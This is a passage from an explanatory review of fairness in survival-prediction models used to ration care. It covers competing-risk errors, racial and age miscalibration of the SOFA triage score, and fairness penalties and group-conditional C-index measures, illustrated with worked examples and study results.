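| Estimate if other deaths count as censoring | 20% | 20% |

The estimate is too high for both groups, but much more so for group 1, whose members die more often of other causes. A programme to prevent heart attacks would treat the groups as equally at risk, although group 2 has 50% more heart attacks.

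Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, prove a general rule for the size of this error. The estimate that treats other deaths as censoring counts everyone who would have a heart attack by a given date if nothing else killed them, while the true risk counts only those who live long enough to have it. The excess, as a share of the inflated estimate, is therefore the chance that someone who would have had a heart attack by that date dies of something else first. In group 1 this is (20 − 12)/20, or 40%, and in group 2 it is 10%. The difference between these two numbers measures how unequally the error affects the groups.

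A more flexible model does not remove the error. The researchers simulated 25 datasets of 30,000 people each, with two groups and two competing events, so they knew every person's true risk. They fitted four kinds of model, three of them neural networks, both with and without accounting for the competing event. When the models treated the competing event as censoring, all four overestimated risk, roughly as the theorem predicts.

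In the Framingham Heart Study, which followed 4,434 people for more than 20 years, 25.6% of those aged 50 or over at the start died of other causes before developing cardiovascular disease, compared with 11.0% of younger people. Correcting for these deaths generally improved the neural networks' predicted risks and narrowed the gap in accuracy between older and younger people. It barely changed how well the models ranked patients. The best model's C-index over ten years was 0.830 with the correction and 0.829 without it. The correction did not improve the simpler Cox model.

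The Framingham results are weaker evidence than the simulations. In theory, the error grows as more people die of other causes, so the correction should matter more over longer periods. But the correction helped the best model most over one year and did not change its overall error over ten years.

Small changes in predicted risk still matter when treatment depends on a threshold. American guidelines suggest cholesterol-lowering drugs for many people over 40 whose ten-year risk is at least 10%. With the corrected model, 1.8% of people over 40 would avoid unnecessary treatment, but 0.2% would miss treatment they needed. Jeanselme and colleagues report that the uncorrected model's excess overtreatment was 3.5 times as large for men as for women. They attribute this to deaths from other causes, but the rates of such deaths were similar, at 18.9% for men and 16.8% for women. Men had nearly twice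 as much cardiovascular disease, which may have put more of them near the threshold.

Treating another event as censoring is sometimes appropriate. Allocating organs requires estimating how long each patient would live without a transplant, so it makes sense to treat transplants as censoring. Maryland's home-care programme is different because some applicants will die at home without ever entering a nursing home. A model that treats those deaths as censoring will overstate how many of the frailest applicants will enter one. Jeanselme and colleagues suggest correcting existing scores by multiplying each person's risk by the chance that no competing event happens first, but they have not tested this.

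### The SOFA score and ventilators

The most studied case of unequal accuracy in rationing is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. Doctors designed it in the 1990s to describe how sick intensive-care patients were, not to predict who would live. It gives 0 to 4 points for problems in each of six areas: breathing, blood pressure, the kidneys, the liver, blood clotting and consciousness. Many American states adopted it in their "crisis standards of care", the plans for rationing intensive care in an emergency. Patients with low scores get priority because they are assumed to have the best chance of surviving.

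In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) applied three such plans to the records of 95,549 patients at 118 hospitals. Black and white patients had almost the same distribution of scores, with a median of 4 in both groups. But among patients with low scores, Black patients died less often than white patients. In the top priority group of a plan from Pennsylvania, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of white patients died in hospital.

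The study found that, in the top priority group, Black patients had 35% lower odds of death than white patients after adjustment for differences between hospitals. Its headline result, that Black patients had 2% lower odds of death than white patients with the same score, makes the gap seem trivial, but that figure comes from a term in the model for how race changes the effect of the score.

*Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern among 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, about a quarter of them Black. SOFA predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white patients. LAPS2, a more complex score based on laboratory tests, did too, although it ranked patients by risk more accurately (AUC 0.76 versus 0.68) and its predicted risks were closer to actual death rates.

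### How many patients would lose priority

Miller and colleagues estimated how many Black patients these plans would wrongly put in a lower group. They found that raising the cut-offs for Black patients by two points equalized the adjusted odds of death between Black and white patients who qualified for care. In a severe shortage, when only the top group gets care, this change would qualify another 2,601 Black patients for care under the Pennsylvania plan, or 15.6% of all Black admissions. The figures were 9.0% under New York's plan and 6.5% under Maryland's, which both have more generous cut-offs for the top group.

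In a mild shortage, when the Pennsylvania plan would turn away only the bottom group, the figure was 2.3% of all Black patients, but 57% of those the plan would turn away.

The estimate of 15.6% is probably too high. The extra patients would come from the second priority group, in which 10.9% of Black patients and 12.4% of white patients died. Moving them up equalizes the average death rates in the top group, but it also puts them ahead of white patients whose chances of survival are almost as good. Cut-offs that matched individual patients' actual chances would probably move fewer people.

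In a simulation, Ashana and colleagues estimated that 9.4% of all Black patients would wrongly miss the top priority group. They also report a figure of 81.6%, which is the share of Black patients in the lower groups who belonged in the top one, not of all Black patients. One of the researchers explains this in Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores Could Divert Scarce Critical Care Resources* and calls the simulation "rudimentary".

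In a third simulation, Li, Mao and colleagues looked directly at who would get a ventilator if only about half of those needed were available. Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, used the records of 5,271 admissions to Northwestern Medicine's hospitals near Chicago. Under a SOFA-based plan, 73.6% of Black patients and 79.1% of white patients who needed a ventilator received one. A lottery gave ventilators to about 75.7% of each group but saved fewer lives. The simulation does not show how much of the gap under the SOFA-based plan came from errors in SOFA and how much from real differences in how ill the patients were.

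### The kidney component and age

Creatinine, which SOFA uses to score kidney function, explains part of SOFA's error. When Miller and colleagues tested the six components separately, Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than white patients with the same kidney score. At the same clotting score, their odds were 9% higher. The other four components showed no significant difference.

Black and white patients differ in their normal creatinine levels, and long-term kidney disease is also more common among Black patients. In Miller and colleagues' data, 20.4% of Black patients and 11.9% of white patients had a history of kidney disease. These patients may have high creatinine on an ordinary day, but SOFA gives them the same points as people whose kidneys have just failed.

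Ashana and colleagues found that leaving creatinine out of SOFA reduced the difference in calibration between Black and white patients. This supports changing the kidney component, though dropping it would remove a real sign of danger in patients whose kidneys have suddenly failed. A score that compared each patient's creatinine with their usual level could keep that information, but many emergency patients have no earlier test on record.

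Age is another possible explanation, since SOFA ignores it and Black patients in intensive care are younger on average. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) studied 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 hospitals during the pandemic. They selected the sample so that 90% of admissions had Covid. They built their models on data from the Chicago area and tested them on data from the St Louis area. The table shows the share of periods on life support that ended in death or a move to hospice care.

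| | Actual | Predicted from SOFA | Predicted from SOFA and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago area, Black patients | 20.5% | 23.6% | 22.7% |
| Chicago area, white patients | 25.9% | 22.9% | 24.6% |
| St Louis area, Black patients | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| St Louis area, white patients | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |

SOFA's predictions are almost the same for Black and white patients, although their death rates differ. This resembles the averaging model, and in St Louis SOFA's AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Adding age raised the AUC to 0.62 and brought the predictions closer to the truth for both groups, but most of the error for Black patients remained. Miller and colleagues likewise still found a racial difference after adjusting for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

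SOFA's errors by age were much larger than its errors by race. In St Louis, it predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but only 5% did. For patients over 80, it predicted 14%, but 31% died. A plan that ranks patients by SOFA would therefore turn away many young people who would probably survive.

### Studies that found little or no difference

Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, scored 1,127 patients at two hospitals during the first summer of the pandemic, using a plan that combined SOFA with points for illnesses that shorten life. After adjusting for other differences, they found the same average priority score for Black and white patients, with a margin of error of about 12% either way. Counting long-term illnesses lowered the priority of 16% of patients in each group. But in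 Miller and colleagues' much larger sample, a similar rule lowered the priority of 9.6% of Black patients and 6.8% of white patients.

Equal priority does not show that a score is accurate. The result from Gershengorn and colleagues is evidence about independence but not sufficiency, because it does not compare death rates among patients with the same score. Miller and colleagues also found nearly identical scores for Black and white patients, and they found the problem with accuracy only when they looked at who survived.

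Studies of other Covid patients did find differences in the scores. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that, among 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven system, Black patients were more likely than white patients to score 6 or above, but Hispanic patients were not. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also reports higher scores for Black patients, but no significant difference in deaths or admissions to intensive care. One would expect this pattern if SOFA overstates Black patients' risk.

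A new version of the score, SOFA-2, appeared in October 2025 with updated thresholds and treatments. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 64,015 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital. SOFA-2 ranked patients about equally well in every recorded racial group, but the actual odds of death ranged from about 23% below the prediction for Hispanic patients to 3% above it for Asian patients. The errors by age were larger, from 36% below the prediction for patients under 45 to 48% above it for those 75 or over.

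This is encouraging, but the hospital had no record of race for 14.3% of the patients. These patients died at almost twice the overall rate, and SOFA-2 badly underestimated their risk. If many of them belonged to one racial group, the comparison between recorded groups could be misleading.

Even a perfectly accurate score could give some groups less care. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) examined 498 patients at six Boston-area hospitals who had received priority scores under Massachusetts' plan. The plan put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of all other patients. The evidence is weak because only 12 Black patients were in that group, and neither SOFA nor the other parts of the score differed significantly by race.

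Black patients in the Boston study also died somewhat more often than white patients (26.6% compared with 20.8%), although the difference could be due to chance. If they really were sicker, their lower priority may have accurately reflected their chances of survival. Riviello and colleagues argue that this lower priority can still be unjust, because racism and poor access to care contribute to worse health. A plan that treats the healthiest patients first would then add to that disadvantage, even if it predicted survival accurately.

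## Fairness as equal average predicted risk across groups

If past neglect affects who is ill, or whose illness is recorded, a model can predict the records accurately and still treat a group unfairly. One response is to require a survival model to give every group the same average predicted risk, which is a way of applying independence to survival models. In *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models*, Keya, Islam and colleagues (2020) describe the aim as allocating care independently of patients' demographics, such as age, gender and race.

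Requiring equal average predicted risk across groups can seem odd, since groups often differ in how soon their members die or enter a nursing home. The best argument for it is that health systems have only records of need, which can be wrong.

### When records understate need

Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 older people, and 30 in each group will become unable to manage at home within a year. All 30 in group A enter nursing homes, but only 20 in group B do, because no nearby home will take the other ten and their relatives struggle to look after them. The recorded risk is therefore 30% in A and 20% in B. A model can predict nursing-home admission accurately for both groups and still put B's members too far back in a queue for help at home. Checking its predictions against the records would not reveal this problem, but requiring equal average scores for the two groups would correct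 it.

The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied failed in much the same way, by correctly predicting that hospitals would spend less on Black patients. In *Fair and Interpretable Models for Survival Analysis*, Rahman and Purushotham (2022) deliberately created a false racial gap in predicted survival. They used data on American breast-cancer patients who had all died, and whose predicted survival was similar across races. They then changed some white patients' records to look as if the patients had left the study alive. A neural network trained on the altered records predicted longer survival for white patients than for the others. Adding a fairness penalty made the predictions similar again.

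### Three measures and a penalty

In 2021, Keya and colleagues published the first fair survival models designed for allocating healthcare. They ignore the baseline hazard and compare patients by the factor that multiplies it, h̄(x) = exp(βᵀx). They propose three measures of unfairness, for which lower values are fairer.

The individual measure requires similar patients to have similar scores. It adds up, over every pair of patients,

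max(0, |h̄(xᵢ) − h̄(xⱼ)| − D(xᵢ, xⱼ))

where D is the distance between the two patients' characteristics, multiplied by a scale factor. A pair adds to the total only if their scores differ by more than this distance.

The group measure is the largest gap between any group's average score and the average for everyone:

max over groups a of |E[h̄ | a] − E[h̄]|

The intersectional measure compares subgroups, such as women over 65 and men under 65, and uses ratios instead of differences:

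max over subgroups s, s′ of |log E[h̄ | s] − log E[h̄ | s′]|

Any limit on this gap between subgroups also holds for the broader groups they make up, such as women and men.

Of the four invented patients from the first section, Ada scores 3.0, Ben 1.5, Cleo 0.8 and Dan 1.2. The women average 1.9, the men 1.35 and all four 1.625, so the group gap is 0.275. With women and men as the only subgroups, the intersectional gap is log(1.9/1.35), or 0.34. If the distance between Ben and Dan is 0.2, their score difference of 0.3 exceeds it by 0.1, which adds 0.1 to the individual measure.

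An ordinary Cox model is trained to maximise L, the logarithm of the partial likelihood. The fair version instead minimises

−L(β) + λF(β)

where F is one of the three measures and λ is the weight on fairness. When λ is zero, this is the ordinary Cox model. To choose λ, Keya and colleagues tried a range of values on data kept out of training. They picked the fairest model whose C-index was no more than 5% below the ordinary model's.

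That limit is looser than it sounds, because guessing already gives a C-index of 0.5. For a model with a C-index of 0.74, a 5% fall removes about 15% of its advantage over guessing.

### Results on three datasets

Three datasets stood in for a waiting list. COMPAS covers criminal reoffending, FLC comes from a study of whether a blood protein predicts death, and SUPPORT covers seriously ill hospital patients, 68% of whom died during the study. The table compares an ordinary Cox model with one trained using the group penalty.

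| Dataset | People | Groups | Group gap: ordinary | Group gap: penalised | C-index: ordinary | C-index: penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 10,314 | Black and white | 0.4198 | 0.0765 | 0.6648 | 0.6577 |
| FLC | 7,874 | Up to 65 and over 65 | 3.0027 | 0.2879 | 0.8030 | 0.7768 |
| SUPPORT | 9,105 | Up to 65 and over 65 | 0.2836 | 0.0628 | 0.7375 | 0.7081 |

The penalty cut the group gap by 78% to 90%, while the C-index fell by 1% to 4%. Other versions lost more accuracy, because the 5% limit applied only to the data used to choose λ. On the COMPAS test data, the individual penalty reduced the Cox model's C-index from 0.6648 to 0.5899, a loss of almost half its advantage over guessing.

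Keya and colleagues' fair Cox models all beat the ordinary Cox model on all three fairness measures. They write that this holds for all their fair models, but when they added the penalties to the neural network DeepSurv, the result was less fair than ordinary DeepSurv in six of 27 comparisons. For example, the group penalty raised the intersectional gap from 0.8660 to 1.4588 on COMPAS and from 0.2048 to 1.0103 on SUPPORT. On FLC, the intersectional penalty raised the group gap from 0.0258 to 0.2455.

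One likely reason is that the group measure depends on the scale of the scores, which is arbitrary in a Cox model. Dividing every score by ten divides the group gap by ten but leaves the partial likelihood and the queue unchanged, and adjusting the baseline hazard can keep the survival predictions the same too. A neural network can rescale its scores by changing a constant term, which the ordinary Cox model lacks.

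The FLC results show how much the group gap depends on the scale of a model's scores. Before any penalty, the gap was 3.0027 for the Cox model and 0.0258 for the neural network, more than a hundred times smaller. Yet the highest subgroup average was 17 times the lowest in the Cox model and 12.5 times the lowest in the network. A network can therefore keep the group penalty low by making all its scores tiny, even while the ratios between subgroups grow. Some of the increase on COMPAS and SUPPORT may instead have occurred because the group penalty covered only race or age, while the intersectional measure also covered other characteristics.

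### Lower gaps with the same queue

An ordinary Cox model cannot rescale its scores this way, but it can lower all three measures by shrinking its coefficients, the weights in β, towards zero. Halving every coefficient replaces each patient's score with its square root. The table shows the effect for the four patients of either halving the original coefficients or cutting them by 90%, assuming a distance of 0.2 between every pair of patients.

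| | Original | Coefficients halved | Coefficients cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3.00 | 1.73 | 1.12 |
| Ben | 1.50 | 1.22 | 1.04 |
| Dan | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Cleo | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Individual measure | 5.7 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Group gap | 0.275 | 0.077 | 0.009 |
| Intersectional gap | 0.342 | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| C-index | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

By the end, the individual measure is perfect and the other two have fallen by at least 95%, but the order of the queue has not changed. A better fairness value therefore need not change who gets care. The same is true of any Cox model, because as the coefficients approach zero, every score approaches 1 and all the gaps shrink toward zero, but the order stays the same until the coefficients reach zero.

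Shrinking makes the model fit the data less well, so training will also tend to reduce the penalty in other ways, such as changing the weight on age. The C-index fell for most of the fair models, which means that some patients changed places in the ranking. But several results look like shrinkage. On FLC, the individual penalty cut the Cox model's group gap by 85% while its C-index rose slightly, from 0.8030 to 0.8054. On SUPPORT, the individual penalty, which doesn't use group membership, left a smaller group gap (0.0041) than the group penalty did (0.0628). It also ranked patients slightly better but had a lower partial likelihood, as one would expect if the scores had moved closer together without much change in their order.

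Keya and colleagues think the individual penalty helps groups because fairness to every individual is a stricter requirement than fairness to groups. Shrinkage is a simpler explanation. They do not report how many people from each group reach the front of the queue, which one would need to know to tell the two explanations apart.

Hu and Chen (2024), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out a related weakness in the individual penalty, that it only encourages predictions to change gradually as patients' characteristics change. *Individual Fairness under Uncertainty* (2023) also criticizes the penalty for not explicitly using how long people survived.

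Shrinkage does matter when a programme uses the predicted risks themselves, for example to accept everyone above a threshold. Penalties can also damage the predictions in other ways. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so zero is perfect and predicting 50% for everyone gives about 0.25. On FLC, the group penalty raised the neural network's Brier score from 0.22 to 0.74, which is much worse than predicting 50% for everyone. Its C-index barely changed, so it still ranked people about as well as before.

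### When groups really do differ

The main objection to independence is that groups can differ in their real need. Hu and Chen criticize Keya and colleagues' measures for using only predictions, without comparing them with actual outcomes. Their example is age, which often strongly predicts health. In the FLC and SUPPORT datasets, the group penalty pushes the model to predict the same average risk of death for people over 65 as for younger people. Xie and Ge (2025), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis*, add that men die at a higher rate than women after a breast-cancer diagnosis, so equal predictions would be wrong for both.

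Such errors can put people with less need ahead of people with more. Suppose a home-care programme has equal numbers of older and younger applicants, and the average risk of entering a nursing home is 30% for the older group and 10% for the younger. To give both groups an average of 20%, a model could cut every older applicant's risk by a third and double every younger applicant's. An older person with a true risk of 40% would then score 27%, while a younger person with a true risk of 15% would score 30%.

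A defender can reply that independence should apply only where the difference in recorded risk has no good medical explanation. There is little reason to think that doctors' neglect of the young explains why older hospital patients die more often. But if Black applicants enter nursing homes less often than equally frail white applicants, poor access is a plausible cause. On this view, requiring equal averages is a way to correct a particular fault in the records.

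That position is much better, but anyone applying the remedy then needs evidence of the fault, because neglect can have opposite effects. It can hide people's illnesses from the records or make them sicker.

| Effect of neglect on a group | If the highest-risk patients go first, equal averages | If the likeliest survivors go first, equal averages |
|---|---|---|
| Hides illness, so recorded risk is too low | raise its priority | lower its priority |
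| Causes illness, so recorded risk is high and accurate | lower its priority | raise its priority |

In a programme like Maryland's, which puts people at the highest risk first, equal averages would help a neglected group only if the records understate its need. If neglect has made its members frailer, equalising the averages would lower their predicted risk, and they would get less help because they had been neglected. Even when the records understate a group's need, equal averages correct the error by the right amount only if the groups' true needs are equal.

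Causal methods may help explain why groups differ. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) studies survival after admission to intensive care and separates the gap between racial groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects over time. An indirect effect works through something that race influences, such as a chronic illness. A spurious effect comes from a cause that race and survival share. This analysis could show whether a gap comes mainly from how ill people are when they arrive. But it can't account for illnesses that nobody recorded, and someone still has to decide which causes should affect a patient's priority.

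### Penalties that account for censoring

Rahman and Purushotham apply the individual and group measures to predicted survival probabilities instead of hazard multipliers. A probability has a fixed scale, so a model can no longer lower the group gap by dividing every score by ten, but it can still do so by moving all its predictions towards the average.

They also handle censoring differently, by giving each patient a "pseudo-value" that stands in for the unknown outcome. A patient's pseudo-value is n times the Kaplan–Meier estimate for all n patients, minus (n − 1) times the estimate without that patient. In the first section, the estimated one-year survival for the four patients was 37.5%. Without Ben it is 33.3%, so his pseudo-value is 4 × 0.375 − 3 × 0.333, or 0.5. Ada's is 0, Cleo's is −0.5 and Dan's is 1.5. Pseudo-values are not probabilities, since they can fall below 0 or above 1,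 but the average of these four is exactly the original 37.5%. A neural network can learn to predict them like any other number, without special treatment for censored patients such as Ben.

One version of the method corrects for unequal censoring by weighting patients. If people like Cleo had a 50% chance of remaining under observation, she counts twice. Rahman and Purushotham also propose a fairness measure that compares censored patients with similar patients whose deaths were recorded, so that leaving a study early does not by itself change someone's prediction.

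The table shows results for FLC and for SEER, a dataset of 28,366 breast-cancer patients. The gap is between age groups in FLC and between racial groups in SEER. Both fair models used the individual penalty.

| | FLC: group gap | FLC: Brier score | SEER: group gap | SEER: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Cox model | 0.209 | 0.149 | 0.112 | 0.153 |
| Keya and colleagues' fair Cox model | 0.208 | 0.149 | 0.102 | 0.151 |
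| Pseudo-value network | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.065 | 0.165 |
| Pseudo-value network with censoring weights | 0.090 | 0.462 | 0.033 | 0.474 |

The plain pseudo-value network narrowed both gaps while making the predictions only slightly worse. Adding the weights narrowed the gaps further but made the predictions worse than giving everyone a 50% chance of survival. Part of the age gap surely reflects a real difference in risk, so it isn't clear that a smaller gap is fairer. Rahman and Purushotham were also surprised to find that Keya and colleagues' models behaved almost exactly like ordinary Cox models.

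### Reducing what predictions reveal about group

Two groups can have the same average predicted survival even if one has many very short and very long predictions and the other has none. In *Fair Survival Time Prediction via Mutual Information Minimization*, Do, Chang and colleagues (2023) therefore try to make the whole distribution of predicted survival times the same in every group. They penalize the mutual information between group and predicted survival time, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. It is zero only when the two are independent.

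To estimate it, the method trains two neural networks against each other:

1. The survival model predicts a distribution of survival times for each patient, and the method draws one time from it.
2. A second network receives pairs made up of a group and a survival time. Some pairs are genuine, and in others the groups have been shuffled. It learns to tell them apart.
3. The survival model adjusts its weights to fit the data while making the second network's task harder.

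Do and colleagues compared this with Keya and colleagues' group penalty, using the same kind of neural Cox model for both. The groups were women and men in FLC and the Framingham heart study, and racial groups in SUPPORT. All changes in the table are relative to the model without a penalty.

| | FLC | Framingham | SUPPORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gap in average predicted survival (percentage points) | 1.49 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
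| Do and colleagues: change in gap | −71% | −4% | −23% |
| Do and colleagues: change in C-index | −0.4% | −0.2% | −0.3% |
| Do and colleagues: change in Brier score | +1% | −0.2% | +1% |
| Keya and colleagues: change in gap | −51% | −25% | −29% |
| Keya and colleagues: change in C-index | −2.9% | −9.1% | −7.4% |
| Keya and colleagues: change in Brier score | +14% | +37% | +39% |

The newer penalty reduced accuracy much less, though it hardly narrowed the gap in Framingham. But the gaps were small to begin with. On SUPPORT, Keya and colleagues' penalty made the Brier score 39% worse and narrowed the gap between groups by less than 0.2 percentage points.

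This retest found large effects from Keya and colleagues' penalty, whereas Rahman and Purushotham found almost none. The results may differ because each team chose its own weight on fairness. On SUPPORT, Do and colleagues got nearly identical results from Keya and colleagues' group and individual penalties and from Hu and Chen's method, which has a different aim. The changes may therefore come more from something the three implementations share than from any particular idea of fairness. Do and colleagues suggest that the Brier scores worsened because all three methods ignore the baseline hazard.

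The mutual-information method did better when the groups had unequal follow-up. When Do and colleagues cut the follow-up of men in FLC from 15 years to as little as seven, ordinary models' Brier scores became more unequal between women and men. The new method still reduced that inequality and worsened the overall Brier score by no more than 5%.

However, equalising predictions did not equalise calibration. Do and colleagues tested their penalty with three kinds of survival model on each dataset. The difference in Brier score between groups narrowed in all nine cases, but the difference in calibration error widened in eight. This widening is consistent with the conflict between independence and sufficiency. In Framingham, where men and women had different survival curves, the penalty moved predictions towards the middle of the two curves.

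Do and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes true survival does not depend on group. Xie and Ge drop this assumption. Their penalty measures how much predictions reveal about group membership among people with the same outcome by a set time, such as death within 30 days. This is a form of separation, so it allows the groups' average risks to differ.

### Newer variants

Other researchers have extended these penalties to new settings. *Fair-DSP* (2023) defines individual and group measures for predictions that change with a patient's condition, which would suit a hospital that reassesses its patients. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) penalises a model when a patient's prediction differs from the average for similar patients.

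Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, adjust a finished model instead of training a new one. They blend its survival curve for each patient with one from a much simpler model:

S(t) = α · S_original(t) + (1 − α) · S_simple(t)

The method chooses α, the weight on the original model, to balance staying close to the original predictions against narrowing the gap between groups' average survival curves. A hospital could apply the method to commercial software without seeing how the software works, and wouldn't need to know a new patient's group.

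Zhao and Ng tested it on 481 heart-attack patients and 1,129 employees who might leave their jobs, with gender as the protected characteristic. In the heart data, the versions that narrowed the gap most also lost the most accuracy. The heart results depend on fewer than 100 patients, because a fifth of the data was set aside for testing.

Blending can also narrow the gap without changing anyone's place in the queue. If the simple model gave every patient the same survival curve, setting α to 0.25 would cut the gap by 75% and leave the order unchanged. The simple model for the heart patients came close to doing so, because it used only the length of each patient's hospital stay.

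## Fairness as equal accuracy across groups

Under another view of fairness, groups' average predicted risks may differ, but the model should rank people equally well whatever their group. Hu and Chen prefer this view for healthcare. If older patients die sooner, the predictions should reflect that, but they should be as accurate for the old as for the young.

Wang and colleagues draw a moral basis for this view from the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that people should have equal chances to succeed whatever their background, and that inequalities are justified only if they benefit the worst off. In a queue for care, the first principle means that equally needy patients should have the same chance of being ranked correctly, and the second means that the sickest should come first. Ranking errors make sicker patients wait behind less sick ones, so a model that makes most of its errors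 on one group harms that group most.

### Concordance imparity

The simplest test is to measure ranking accuracy separately for each group and compare. Zhang and Weiss (2023), in *Fair Decision-making Under Uncertainty*, a paper they first presented in 2021, turned this into a measure called concordance imparity. Zhang and Weiss (2022), in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, set out the calculation in full:

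1. Pair each patient in a group with every other patient, from any group, and keep the comparable pairs.
2. Find the share of these pairs that the model orders correctly, counting tied scores as half. This is the group's concordance fraction.
3. Take the largest difference between any two groups' fractions.

Of the four patients from the first section, Ada and Cleo are women. All three of Ada's pairs are in the right order. Cleo's pair with Ada is right and her pair with Dan is wrong, so the women's fraction is 4/5. The men have three pairs, of which only Dan's with Cleo is wrong, so their fraction is 2/3. The imparity is 0.13. Unlike the penalties of Keya and colleagues, this measure uses patients' actual outcomes, and shrinking all the scores cannot improve it because only their order counts.

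Four patients are far too few for a meaningful figure, but estimates from much larger groups can also be imprecise. In a group of 100 patients of whom 20 die, a C-index of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. If a model ranked two such groups equally well, their measured C-indices would still differ by about 0.08 on average. The estimates are therefore least reliable for small minorities. Because imparity is the largest gap between groups, it also tends to grow as the analyst compares more of them.

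Accuracy can also differ between groups when the model estimates every risk correctly. Suppose half of one group has a 40% risk of dying within a year and half has a 10% risk, while in another group the risks are 30% and 20%. A model that estimates these risks exactly gets a C-index of 0.70 in the first group and 0.57 in the second, because people with similar risks are harder to put in order. The only way to make accuracy equal would then be to rank people in the first group less accurately than the data allow.

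### Which measures detect bias

Sonabend and colleagues tested how well eight common measures of a survival model's performance reveal that the model serves one group badly. They degraded one group's data in each of 29 datasets, using two separate methods. They imitated bad measurement by shuffling the characteristics of a growing share of the group's members, and under-representation by removing more and more members. After each step, they trained a random survival forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and compared its performance in the two groups.

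Both versions of the C-index tested detected both kinds of damage. As the damage rose from 0 to 90%, the gap in C-index between groups widened by about 0.11 with shuffled records and 0.07 with missing people. Two measures of error in the predicted probabilities, one of them a Brier score, also detected both. Calibration measures did less well. One that compares the predicted number of deaths with the actual number responded strongly to missing people but barely to shuffled records. Another, D-calibration, which checks the predicted survival curves as a whole, did not clearly detect either.

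This test suits the C-index because both kinds of damage destroy information about who in the group is at higher risk. Sonabend and colleagues did not test a model that understates everyone's risk in one group by the same proportion. A C-index calculated separately for each group cannot detect that error.

### Ranking people from different groups

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed a measure designed for that kind of error, the group-conditional C-index:

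xCI(a, b) = Pr(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, Gᵢ = a, Gⱼ = b)

Here R is a person's risk score, T is the time of the event and G is the group. The index is the probability that someone from group a who has the event before someone from group b also had the higher risk score of the two. With two groups, there are four indices, two within groups and two across them.

The next table applies the index to the earlier programme with 20 places and 50 candidates in each of groups A and B. For simplicity, it compares people who die within the year with people who survive it, and counts ties as half.

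| | Accurate model | Model that understates B's risks by 30% | Model that gives everyone in B 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people in A | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both people in B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| A's member dies, B's survives | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| B's member dies, A's survives | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary C-index | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Concordance imparity | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The understating model gives B none of the 20 places, yet its C-index is 0.71 within A, within B and overall. Concordance imparity does not detect the error either, because each cross-group pair counts once towards A's fraction and once towards B's, so a wrongly ordered pair lowers both, whichever group it favours. Only the cross-group indices show the error. The model orders the pair correctly 92% of the time when the person who dies is from A, but does no better than guessing when that person is from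 B.

The averaging model also gives B no places, but its cross-group indices are nearly equal, and the fault appears only in the within-B index. Anyone checking a model therefore needs all four indices.

Wang and colleagues prove that the ordinary C-index is a weighted average of the group-conditional ones. Every comparable pair belongs to exactly one combination of groups, depending on who had the event first. If a combination contains S(a, b) pairs, the model orders S(a, b) · xCI(a, b) of them correctly. Adding up the correct pairs and dividing by the total number of pairs, S, gives:

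C = Σ [S(a, b) / S] · xCI(a, b)

The weights depend on how often each kind of pair occurs. If members of one group rarely have the event first, the model can misrank most of the pairs in which they do and still have a good C-index.

### When a gap is not an error

In the first section's example of conflicting fairness criteria, each of the two groups has 100 patients, and 40 in group 1 and 20 in group 2 die within a year. Every score is perfectly calibrated, and the C-index is 0.75 within each group. But when the patient who dies is from group 1 and the survivor is from group 2, the model ranks the pair correctly 90% of the time. When the patient who dies is from group 2 and the survivor is from group 1, it does so only 60% of the time. Pairs of this second kind make up a seventh of the total, so the overall C-index is 0.79.

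Someone who accepts separation will call this unfair, because group 2's dying patients are more likely to end up behind people who survive, but someone who accepts sufficiency will not. Adding ten percentage points to every score in group 2 would nearly close the gap, bringing the indices to 0.81 and 0.84, but it would put each group 2 patient ahead of group 1 patients with the same risk.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and show mathematically that raising one group's scores improves the cross-group index in one direction and worsens it in the other, while both within-group indices stay the same. They still prefer separation for scarce care because, they argue, it gives people with similar needs similar chances. Their index measures how far a model departs from that ideal, but a gap alone does not show that the predictions are wrong.

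### Estimating the index from incomplete records

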